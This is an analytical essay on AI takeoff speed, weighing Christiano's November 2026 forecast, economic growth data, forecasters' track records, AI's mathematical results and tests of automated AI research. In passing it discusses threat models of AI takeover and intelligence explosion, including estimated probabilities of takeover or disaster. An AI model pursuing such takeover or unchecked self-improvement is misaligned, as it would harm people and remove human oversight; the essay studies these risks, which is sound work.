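This is a good reply, because any of the sequences the forecast rules out could happen and would count against Christiano. But none of them involves a theorem, so AI could have proved every open conjecture in 2026 without contradicting the forecast. A gradualist who relies on this reply can say that the mathematics is consistent with the forecast, but can't also count it as evidence for the forecast.

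### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

On 16 November, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

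The forecast came four days before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it was not a reaction to the proof. Constantin reports that Christiano, the best-known gradualist, pointed to METR's finding and to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He therefore treated mathematics as evidence about how soon superintelligence might come.

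The forecast departs less from Christiano's earlier view than it seems to, because a slow takeoff in his sense was always going to speed up. He had once guessed that when AI did most of the work of AI research, progress would run about twice as fast, with efficiency doubling every six months instead of every year. After that he expected roughly hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the simplest version, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, adding up to a year. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how someone can believe in smooth progress and still fear superintelligence within twelve months. METR's estimate of a doubled pace resembles Christiano's starting point, although people still do much of the research.

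He had also never been certain of a slow takeoff. In 2022 he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and said an olympiad gold would raise that to 50%. Even if superintelligence within a year would always mean a fast takeoff, the one-in-three chance he gives it is only slightly above 30% and well below 50%.

Christiano's dates have moved much more. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, which is under 2% a year if spread evenly. His later estimate of one in three for a single year is about twenty times that, and it is for something at least as advanced. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the change the same way in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarking that apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

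Besides changing his dates, Christiano spoke of a possible "rapid intelligence explosion" driven by the automation of AI research, and saw very little chance that the transition would look smooth. Cotra observed in February that many people now expect human-level AI early but think it will take a long time to transform the world. Christiano is not one of them, since his early date is for AI much better than humans at almost everything.

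His 2018 rule about output could still hold in such a year, but only narrowly if the economic effects were immediate. Suppose superintelligence arrived in November 2027. If world output had grown by about 3% a year for the first three of the four years to that date, it would have to grow by 83% in the last year to double over the whole period. Growth of 100% or more in that last year would break the rule.

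The rule would be easier to satisfy if factories, laws and habits delayed the effects of superintelligence. Growth of 3%, 15%, 30% and 50% in successive years would more than double output in four years without doubling it in any single year. Most of that growth would come after superintelligence arrived. Christiano would then have been right about output, but governments and researchers would not have had the years of visible change beforehand that make a slow takeoff safer.

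## The case that the economy, not mathematics, is the test

A third group, mostly economists and people who study how organisations adopt new technology, thinks the theorems are poor evidence for either forecast. They argue that takeoff matters because of its effects on the world, and that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far changed little outside mathematics. They would therefore judge the forecasts by output and investment.

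The definitions support this view only in part. Christiano's rule is based on world output and Cotra's measure on progress in physical technology, so no theorem can satisfy or violate either. But Bostrom and the AI Futures Project time a takeoff by what AI can do. Under their definitions, a fast takeoff could begin and end before it showed up in any economic statistic.

### Erdil's doubt about software

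Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long tied his forecasts to economic growth. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, where he then worked, he used US growth above 5% a year as the marker for the arrival of transformative AI, and guessed that this was three decades or more away. On 27 November 2026, a week after the Riemann proof, he debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion takes AI past every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10–20%.

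Erdil takes this view because he doubts a "software-only singularity", meaning recursive self-improvement with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. To produce an explosion, the self-improvement would have to continue until efficiency had improved by many powers of ten, fast enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to have much confidence that this will happen. If he is right, AI can improve only as fast as people build chip factories and power stations and gather new data, and all of that would show up in the economy along the way.

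Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Reaching Erdil's milestones would be better evidence that AI can replace ordinary workers than proving a theorem is.

The two men agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart. Erdil put the chance of reaching 2029 without an explosion at about 80%, and Kokotajlo put it at a little under 50%, so that outcome would favour Erdil by less than two to one.

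Erdil has also shortened his forecast by about 15 years in under two years. In an earlier interview with Patel, in 2025, he said human-level AI was "another 3 decades" off. He had said on the Epoch AI podcast that unexpectedly quick progress in mathematics was one reason he had already shortened his timelines. So he treats mathematics as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, but he doesn't think it shows that software can improve itself without more chips and data.

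### Running out of problems

In *mathematics and compounding*, the writer Dan Davies (2026) makes a different objection, that people confuse a step change with compound growth. In his example, if AI replaces all the world's lawyers by 2030, it can't replace them again in 2031. Growth of 20% a year therefore requires AI to transform something new and equally large every year. Ten years of such growth would multiply output about sixfold.

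Davies thinks mathematics has reached this point before the economy. AI may soon solve practically every problem that mathematicians now find interesting. After that, the remaining work is finding new problems worth solving, the hardest part of mathematics, and progress slows to the pace at which people can find them. AI could pose problems of its own, but if people can't understand them, nobody can tell whether the machines are building anything meaningful. Davies makes an exception for mathematics that someone can check against the real world.

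A reader, Doug Clow, replied that people could also have the machines work out which of their results are useful. He pointed out that AI already applies techniques it devised itself to one practical problem, breaking into online services. This is a good answer where usefulness can be tested, but it doesn't help with pure mathematics, where the value of a result lies mostly in what people learn from it. The supply of problems isn't close to running out, either. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the 4,000 problems it was given.

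For takeoff, the distinction matters less than Davies suggests. He describes a more realistic utopia in which everyone reaches twice Sweden's current living standard and growth then stops. Swedish income per person is roughly three times the world average after adjusting for prices, so world output would have to rise sixfold. Over ten years, that is almost 20% a year, just enough for output to double in four years. The world could therefore pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff through a single large rise in output, even if growth then stopped.

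### How fast people adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument that adoption sets the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. In the newest version of the argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit society's transformation more than those abilities will.

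Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They also ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by replacing part of the testing with computer simulation. So they don't treat slow adoption as inevitable, and a society could shorten the delay by reforming its institutions.

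They also leave room for a fast takeoff. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The first statement concedes a good deal, because believers in fast takeoff predict exactly that discontinuity. Slow adoption is a reason to expect a long delay between AI's abilities and their economic effects, but a much weaker reason to think those abilities will stop short of superintelligence during the delay.

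A speaker on another podcast from Epoch AI disputed that adoption is slow, calling the spread of AI "extraordinarily fast" and saying the expected roadblocks did not seem to exist in practice. Both sides can be right, because starting to use a tool takes far less time than reorganising work around it.

Suppose AI doubles the amount of code that programmers write, but companies release only 30% more software because people still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. If AI raised every industry's output by the same 30% over four years, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year, world output would rise by a little under half, but the rule requires it to double.

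### Growth, investment and sales

World output is growing no faster than before. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027. At 3.1% a year, output rises by 13% in four years. High oil prices are slowing growth and the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage, so the total understates AI's effect, but not by enough to mask a large acceleration.

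The US economy grew by about 2.2% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth was fastest in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what a single quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year. The same release gives 2.2% for the second quarter, and BEA's release for the second quarter gives 2.1% for the first. Growth was only 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. A running estimate cited by Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, shows growth slowing to 2.9% in the current quarter.

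AI's effect on the economy stands out in investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate.

| Measure | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a four-year doubling | 19% | 4 |
| World output, 2026 forecast | 3.1% | 23 |
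| US output, four quarters to September 2026 | 2.2% | 32 |
| US output, third quarter alone | 4.3% | 16 |
| US business investment, third quarter | 12.7% | 6 |
| US investment in software, third quarter | 9.6% | 8 |
| US investment in computers and related equipment, third quarter | 37.4% | 2 |

Only the last row is growing fast enough, and it measures companies' investment in AI rather than the benefits. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever proves useful. The net effect is also smaller than the headline figure. Econbrowser notes that much of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count towards US output. Rainey adds that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell by 3.3%. Heavy investment fits Christiano's expectation that money pours in before a takeoff, but it reflects investors' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

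AI companies' sales are better evidence, since customers pay for work they think is worth the price. But sales have to become enormous before they noticeably affect world output. That output is over $100 trillion a year, so an extra $100 billion in annual sales would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth, even if none of it replaced other spending. Growth of 19% would take about $20 trillion of new output in a year. Suppose sales start at $100 billion and triple every year. They would add about $5 trillion in the fourth year and $16 trillion in the fifth. Sales that kept tripling would therefore give several years' warning of a slow takeoff while their effect on growth was still negligible. Customers may get more value than they pay for, in which case sales would understate AI's effect.

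### Why great ability might not bring great growth

Some economists expect economic growth to stay fairly moderate for a long time, however capable AI becomes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

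They grant that standard theory allows much more. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears and growth can explode. But they argue that five things must all hold for this to happen soon:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on whatever AI can produce.
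- Someone can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. Each industry affects total growth in proportion to its share of spending, and things that become cheap tend to lose their share. If AI makes a fifth of the economy grow by 50% a year, that adds ten percentage points to growth. If those industries shrink to a twentieth of spending because their products have become cheap, they add only two and a half percentage points, even while still growing at 50%. People then spend most of their money on what AI can't supply, such as land or a human carer.

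This argument is as much a problem for gradualists as for anyone else. At 4–5% a year, output takes 14 to 18 years to double, so Moll and Imas's baseline does not include a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Four years of 15% growth would raise it by only 75%, so if they win, US output will almost certainly not have doubled within any four-year period by then, unless the population grows far faster than it does now.

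### What a quiet economy is evidence of

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that they never predicted an early boom. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected modest growth up to the end. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reasons similarly, though he is arguing for superintelligence by 2030, not about growth statistics. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, he says, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. He puts computing at about 1% of the economy, and the well-defined coding tasks that AI does best are a small part of that.

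Patel expects this to change once AI is good at AI research. He thinks AI could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and end that year generally capable in the way people are. It would go from doing a tiny share of the world's work to being able to do most of it. Until then, economists would have little to measure.

The reply works as a defence because the slow-takeoff view predicts 3% growth. But that growth doesn't support the view over its rivals, since Moll and Imas also predict little economic change, for quite different reasons, and so would someone who thought AI had nearly stopped improving. A gradualist can say that the large effects have yet to begin, though this is harder to argue for those who also hold very short timelines.

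### Whether the test comes in time

Suppose world growth is 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF forecasts, and then doubles every year, to 6.8%, 13.6%, 27% and so on. Output would complete a four-year doubling in the second half of 2031 and its first one-year doubling late in 2032. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's rule, but the rule itself would give only about a year's warning before that one-year doubling was complete.

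Observers would see the acceleration sooner than that. Growth of 6.8% in 2028 might be a passing boom, since the world economy grew by over 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. But growth of 13.6% in 2029 would have no modern precedent, and it would be widely known in early 2030, more than two years before output first doubled in a year.

If growth stayed near 3% until 2031 and output doubled in 2032, the figures until then would look the same as if no takeoff were coming. Growth figures are also published late and then revised. BEA raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month, a revision larger than many plausible early effects of AI. If superintelligence arrived within a year, which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, the full-year growth figures for 2027 would come out after it. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster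 if companies press ahead as fast as they can, so waiting for those figures could be dangerous.

The economic test can therefore distinguish the two forecasts in advance only if the takeoff is slow. Any warning of a fast takeoff must come from measures of what AI can do, including how much of AI research it can do itself.

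## Whether the results broke with earlier trends

If measures of what AI can do are the only possible warning of a fast takeoff, it matters whether those measures jumped in 2026. People who say that AI's mathematical ability jumped often combine the claim that the results surprised forecasters with the claim that progress departed from its earlier trend. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because progress that follows the trend will still surprise forecasters who misjudged the trend.

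### How surprised the forecasters were

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. One question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, just after the olympiad gold medals, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered it (LEAP, 2025). For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the median among experts was 60%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within a year of the survey.

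The question's wording makes these forecasts look worse than they were. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under those rules, the Navier–Stokes proof can't count before the autumn of 2028. Mayland's figure for 2030 was about twice the panel's, mainly because he took seriously a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and a rival solved one about 20 months later.

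Other questions had similar conditions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the October 2025 odds for *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* were 86% for no proof, 8% for a proof by people and AI together, and 3% each for people alone and AI alone. Only 20 people had traded. The market requires publication in a prestigious journal, and Alpöge has published Lean code but no paper, so it could still resolve to "no proof".

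Forecasters were less wrong about whether AI would make breakthroughs in mathematics than about when. As of November 2025, the 230 people who had answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%.

The small print can't explain all of the surprise. Mowshowitz notes that in July 2026, four months before the proof, the central estimate on Metaculus for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s. Häggström reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. The October results had already shocked many in the field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of the result on the zeta function's zeros as "complete science fiction". Experts had misjudged the order of events as well as the dates. Leech and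 colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove that result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Mowshowitz reports that afterwards, on one real-money market, the odds of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. He thinks 5% was too low but that the rise was an overreaction. Because the price moved that much on news about a different problem, it is a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing.

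### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

The most useful check of the forecasts covers many measures besides mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
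|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
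| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well, and Hassabis's remark fits that rule. Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

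Todd attributes much of his error to misreading a trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued. Much of his surprise therefore came from expecting a slowdown, rather than from a jump above the recent trend.

He was also wrong about open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Either that gap was always small or AI crossed it unusually quickly, and his scoring doesn't show which.

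### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, the research group that checked Christiano's rule against economic history, has a standard way to measure a jump. Its researchers collect the successive records on some measure and extend the earlier trend to the date of the new record. They then work out how long the old rate of progress would have taken to close the gap:

size of jump in years = (new record − value the trend predicted) ÷ earlier gain per year

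A survey of past technologies found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, on at least one measure.

Most areas of mathematics have no numbers to put into this formula, but work on the Riemann hypothesis does. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. By August 2026 other mathematicians had raised that lower bound to 41.6%, a gain of 8.3 percentage points in 52 years, or about 0.16 points a year. Claude then raised it to 67.2% in one step. That gain of 25.6 points equals about 160 years of progress at the earlier rate.

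The answer depends heavily on where the earlier trend starts. Brian Conrey had reached two-fifths by 1989, and progress after that was so slow that the same jump would have taken almost 600 years at that rate. For October's result, which ruled out zeros in strips of fixed width, the earlier rate was zero, so the formula gives no finite number of years.

Progress in mathematics did break with its earlier trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) claims that nothing like it has happened in the history of science, which is at least arguable on these figures. But the earlier trend in this example reflects human progress. When AI overtakes people who are progressing slowly, the record jumps even if AI has been improving at a constant pace. For takeoff, it is more relevant to compare AI's recent progress with its own earlier progress.

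### AI's own trend

FrontierMath is the best mathematical series for checking whether the results broke with earlier trends. Its problems are far harder than those in school contests, and their answers are known but unpublished. When Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. The top score was 40% about 13 months later and 94% about nine months after that.

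Measured in percentage points, the pace doubled, from about three a month to six. But percentage points can mislead, as Todd found when he reviewed his forecasts. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though the two are the same size on a curve of this kind. Near the top of the scale, a better measure is the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed. The odds are 0.02 at 2%, 0.67 at 40% and 15.7 at 94%. They rose about 33-fold in the first period and 24-fold in the second, or by 31% and then 42% a month.

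At the earlier monthly rate, the second rise would have taken almost 12 months instead of nine, which is a jump of about three months by AI Impacts' measure. Measured in points, the jump would be nine or ten months. Both figures are far below the ten-year jumps AI Impacts looked for.

Some people had predicted this progress by extrapolating from earlier trends. In an interview with Epoch AI, recorded between the 2025 olympiad and the big results of 2026, one of the interviewers said that if the existing trend continued, AI would probably saturate FrontierMath by the end of the following year.

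The Epoch Capabilities Index covers far more than mathematics, combining scores from many tests on one scale so that it can rank models that never took the same test. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. That change came more than a year before the olympiad medals. METR estimates that the pace has since doubled again, relative to that faster period. If both estimates hold, AI now advances very roughly four times as fast as it did in 2023. That is a large acceleration, but it came in two steps over more than two years. When the pace doubles, each calendar year adds only one extra year of progress at the old rate, so it takes a decade to get ten years ahead of the old trend, which AI Impacts would count as a ten-year jump.

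METR measures software tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time reached three hours in April 2026. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought the forecast was on track. Going from three hours to six in eight months would be no faster than the doubling every seven months that METR measured for 2019 to early 2025.

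The task lengths are nonetheless the best evidence that AI advanced faster in mathematics than in other fields. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who in July 2025 had seen no proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the horizon, said in the same Epoch AI interview that no model could do any task that takes a person six months. He expected AI to produce high-quality mathematical research once it could handle software tasks of that length, and he saw nothing special about mathematics in this respect. But AI was producing such research by the autumn of 2026, when the task lengths in METR's series were still measured in hours.

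Part of the explanation may be that the two figures use different standards of success. METR's three hours is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, while OpenAI's model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems in October. METR's curves typically put the length for 50% success at roughly five times the length for 80%. If one extends such a curve to lower success rates, a model with an 80% length of three hours would succeed 9% of the time on tasks of about 220 hours, or five to six working weeks. Nobody has tested the curve that far, and proving theorems differs from writing software in many ways. But the calculation shows that a model can have a few successes on much longer tasks while the 80% length rises at its usual pace.

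### What the olympiad hid

The claim that AI went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months depends on July 2025 being a fair starting point. The details of that year's exam support Epoch AI's view that the medals provided little information.

Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems in steps of five. An exam normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, AI solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25 and failed the one rated 50, a rating Chen has given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved a 40 at the 2024 olympiad, and its language model Deep Think had solved a 30 from the US national contest in May 2025. The gold medals therefore set no record for the hardest problem AI had solved. Because the exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50,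 the results don't show where in that range the models' limit lay.

The improvement was in reliability. The models submitted one answer to each problem and left no logical gaps in any of the five. Epoch AI found nothing in the solutions that was beyond earlier models. On the first problem, the AI proofs used paragraphs of algebra to show something that a person can see from a picture and explain in one sentence.

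AI may have been further along in July 2025 than a medal in a school competition suggests, in which case it improved less over the following 16 months. Or it may have been only slightly above the level of the problems it solved, and the exam results can't show which is true.

### Why famous problems make a poor scale

Plotting AI's progress on open problems requires a measure of how hard each one is, and difficulty has no natural unit. Litt doesn't think the time a person takes to solve a problem is a good measure. A professional mathematician might take longer than a good contestant to solve an olympiad problem, for lack of practice and motivation, and researchers can use any technique. He thinks people often judge difficulty best afterwards, by looking at the proof, but warns that they may then be tempted to decide that whatever a model has just solved was easy.

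A problem's fame isn't a very good measure of its difficulty either, because problems also become famous for being important, easy to state or old. And the public record lists each problem only as solved or unsolved, so an AI that has nearly all of a proof usually gets the same entry as one that has none of it.

A simple model shows how steady progress can produce sudden results. Litt suggested that a new technique may amount to "taking 100 different things and putting them together". Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, each with the same chance *e* of being wrong, and one wrong step ruins the proof. The chance of a correct proof is then (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that better training halves *e* every six months, and that each AI model attempts the same 4,000 problems.

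| Month | Error per step | Chance of a correct proof | Problems solved in one attempt each | Attempts for an even chance at one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 in 5 billion | 0 | 3.4 billion |
| 6 | 10% | 1 in 38,000 | 0 | 26,000 |
| 12 | 5% | 0.6% | 24 | 117 |
| 18 | 2.5% | 8% | 318 | 9 |
| 24 | 1.25% | 28% | 1,137 | 3 |

The error rate falls at a constant pace, but the number of solved problems stays at zero for six months, reaches a few by the end of the first year and rises to hundreds six months later. OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems would fit between the last two rows.

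Open problems make the effect stronger because they are the ones people have failed to solve. An AI can pass through every level of human ability below the one needed to solve them without producing a new theorem. Once it passes that level, it can solve many in the same month because unsolved problems have accumulated over decades.

This model shows that smooth progress could have produced the record of 2026, but not that it did. A new training method that cut the error from 10% to 2.5% overnight would have looked much the same to a newspaper reader. The results between May and August 2026, on unit distances, cycle covers and the Jacobian conjecture, resemble the table's intermediate row, which is slight evidence for a smooth path. But there are few of them, and the companies chose them. The real rise would also be less steep than in the table, because proofs differ in length and an AI that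 notices its mistakes can recover from a bad step.

Roman Sauer's reaction to the October results gives some support to the view that proofs are combinations of known steps. Proofs and Prompts quotes him saying that one of his favourite tricks, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions deeply creative.

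### More computing or better models

Companies can also get better results by letting a model work for longer. A company can multiply the computing it uses on one problem by a thousand once, but can't easily repeat that increase the next year. If the results came mostly from such increases, AI would be temporarily above its trend, and progress should slow afterwards.

Extra computing helped a lot on the 2025 olympiad problems. Epoch AI describes a test in which the group MathArena had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. This took ten to a hundred times the usual computing. The model solved the hardest of the five problems that the gold medallists solved, and came close on two others. A UCLA professor reported getting the full gold-medal score from the same model without further training, only by organising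 its attempts better.

The October results, by contrast, took three hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem, which is tiny next to the Navier–Stokes run that Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts at $10 million or more. The olympiad models had an hour and a half per problem on average, and a doubling of time can't explain the step from contest problems to hundreds of open ones. Clock time is only a loose guide to computing, though, since a service like Pro can run several lines of reasoning at once.

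Litt's account of the earlier models supports the same conclusion. He thought the open problems they had solved were about as hard as easy or medium olympiad questions. When mathematicians asked a model to keep looking for interesting examples in algebraic geometry, it almost always failed. He expected that a model with more computing power would try more things but not have better ideas.

In the last column of the table, cutting the error per step from 10% to 2.5% reduces the attempts needed from 26,000 to nine, so that improvement in the model has the same effect as using almost 3,000 times as much computing. The 3,000 figure is too low if copies of a model keep making the same mistake, because repeating an attempt then helps less. Repetition also works only if something, such as a Lean check, can identify a correct proof.

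Most of the change between July 2025 and October 2026 therefore seems to have come from better models. The effects of better models and longer reasoning can't be fully separated, because developers now train models to reason well for long periods, and a model without that ability would gain little from having three hours. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody outside Anthropic can separate them at all. Claude failed in August and succeeded in November, but in between it had Alpöge's direction and an undisclosed amount of computing, and Anthropic may also have used newer versions of the model.

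That leaves AI's general trend about twice as steep as in 2024 and 2025, and FrontierMath shows no sign of a jump equal to even a year of progress. But FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so it doesn't measure the ability to find new proofs, and with scores at 94% it can hardly register further progress. Epoch AI has since introduced FrontierMath: Open Problems, a version made of unsolved research problems. It does measure that ability, but it began too late to have a long record from before 2026. It is therefore still unknown whether AI's ability to find new proofs rose smoothly or jumped. Outsiders could partly find out by giving the public models of 2024 and 2025 the problems that AI has since solved and grading how far each model gets.

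## Whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research

Even a sudden jump in AI's ability to find proofs would matter for takeoff only if AI also became much better at AI research. Yudkowsky expects it to, because he thinks the same methods will work for anything people can test conclusively. Whether he is right depends on how much of AI research people can test with few resources, and on whether the resulting gains build on one another.

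### What a cheap check makes possible

A quick, automatic check lets developers train a model on huge numbers of scored proofs, and later lets the model try an open problem repeatedly.

Checking an idea in AI research often takes far more computing than checking a proof, because it usually means training a model. Suppose that each of an AI's ideas has a 0.6% chance of working, however much computing it takes to check. The AI needs about 115 attempts for an even chance of success, which is no great obstacle if each check takes little computing. But if each test takes 100 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models, and the AI has 3,000 GPU-hours, it can test only 30 ideas. The chance that any of them works is then about 17%.

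Experiments are also noisy, since two training runs with the same method give slightly different scores. Someone who runs a useless method ten times and reports the best result will, on average, show a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. Checking a false proof ten times in Lean gains nothing, because it fails every time. Even a real improvement on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

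### Which parts of AI research have such a check

Some parts of AI research come close. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In each case a program could score every attempt. But no program can determine which hypotheses a researcher should consider, what evidence would settle a question or when to abandon an approach. Other work falls between these extremes because it has a clear test that is slow or expensive to run.

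| Work | What shows whether it succeeded | How it compares with checking a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | Timing it and comparing its output | Very similar |
| Improving the training of a small model | A score after a short training run | Similar, but noisy |
| Inventing a new training method | Scores from many longer runs | Noisy and expensive |
| Confirming that a method works in the largest models | A very large training run | Allows only a few attempts |
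| Making a model more useful to customers | What customers do with it | Depends on the outside world |
| Choosing a research question, or dropping one | Expert judgement, often much later | No agreed test |

Nobody knows how much each kind of work contributes to AI companies' progress. Epoch AI has begun to study this by dividing these companies' research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that developing frontier AI may depend less on open-ended research than on steadily improving well-specified scores. If so, the kind of skill AI has shown in mathematics could greatly speed up AI research, even if AI never learned to choose good research questions.

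### Tests of AI working alone

Two experiments in 2026 gave AI whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The main test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

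GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. A generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, which the 15% figure accounts for by comparing scores after similar amounts of time. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

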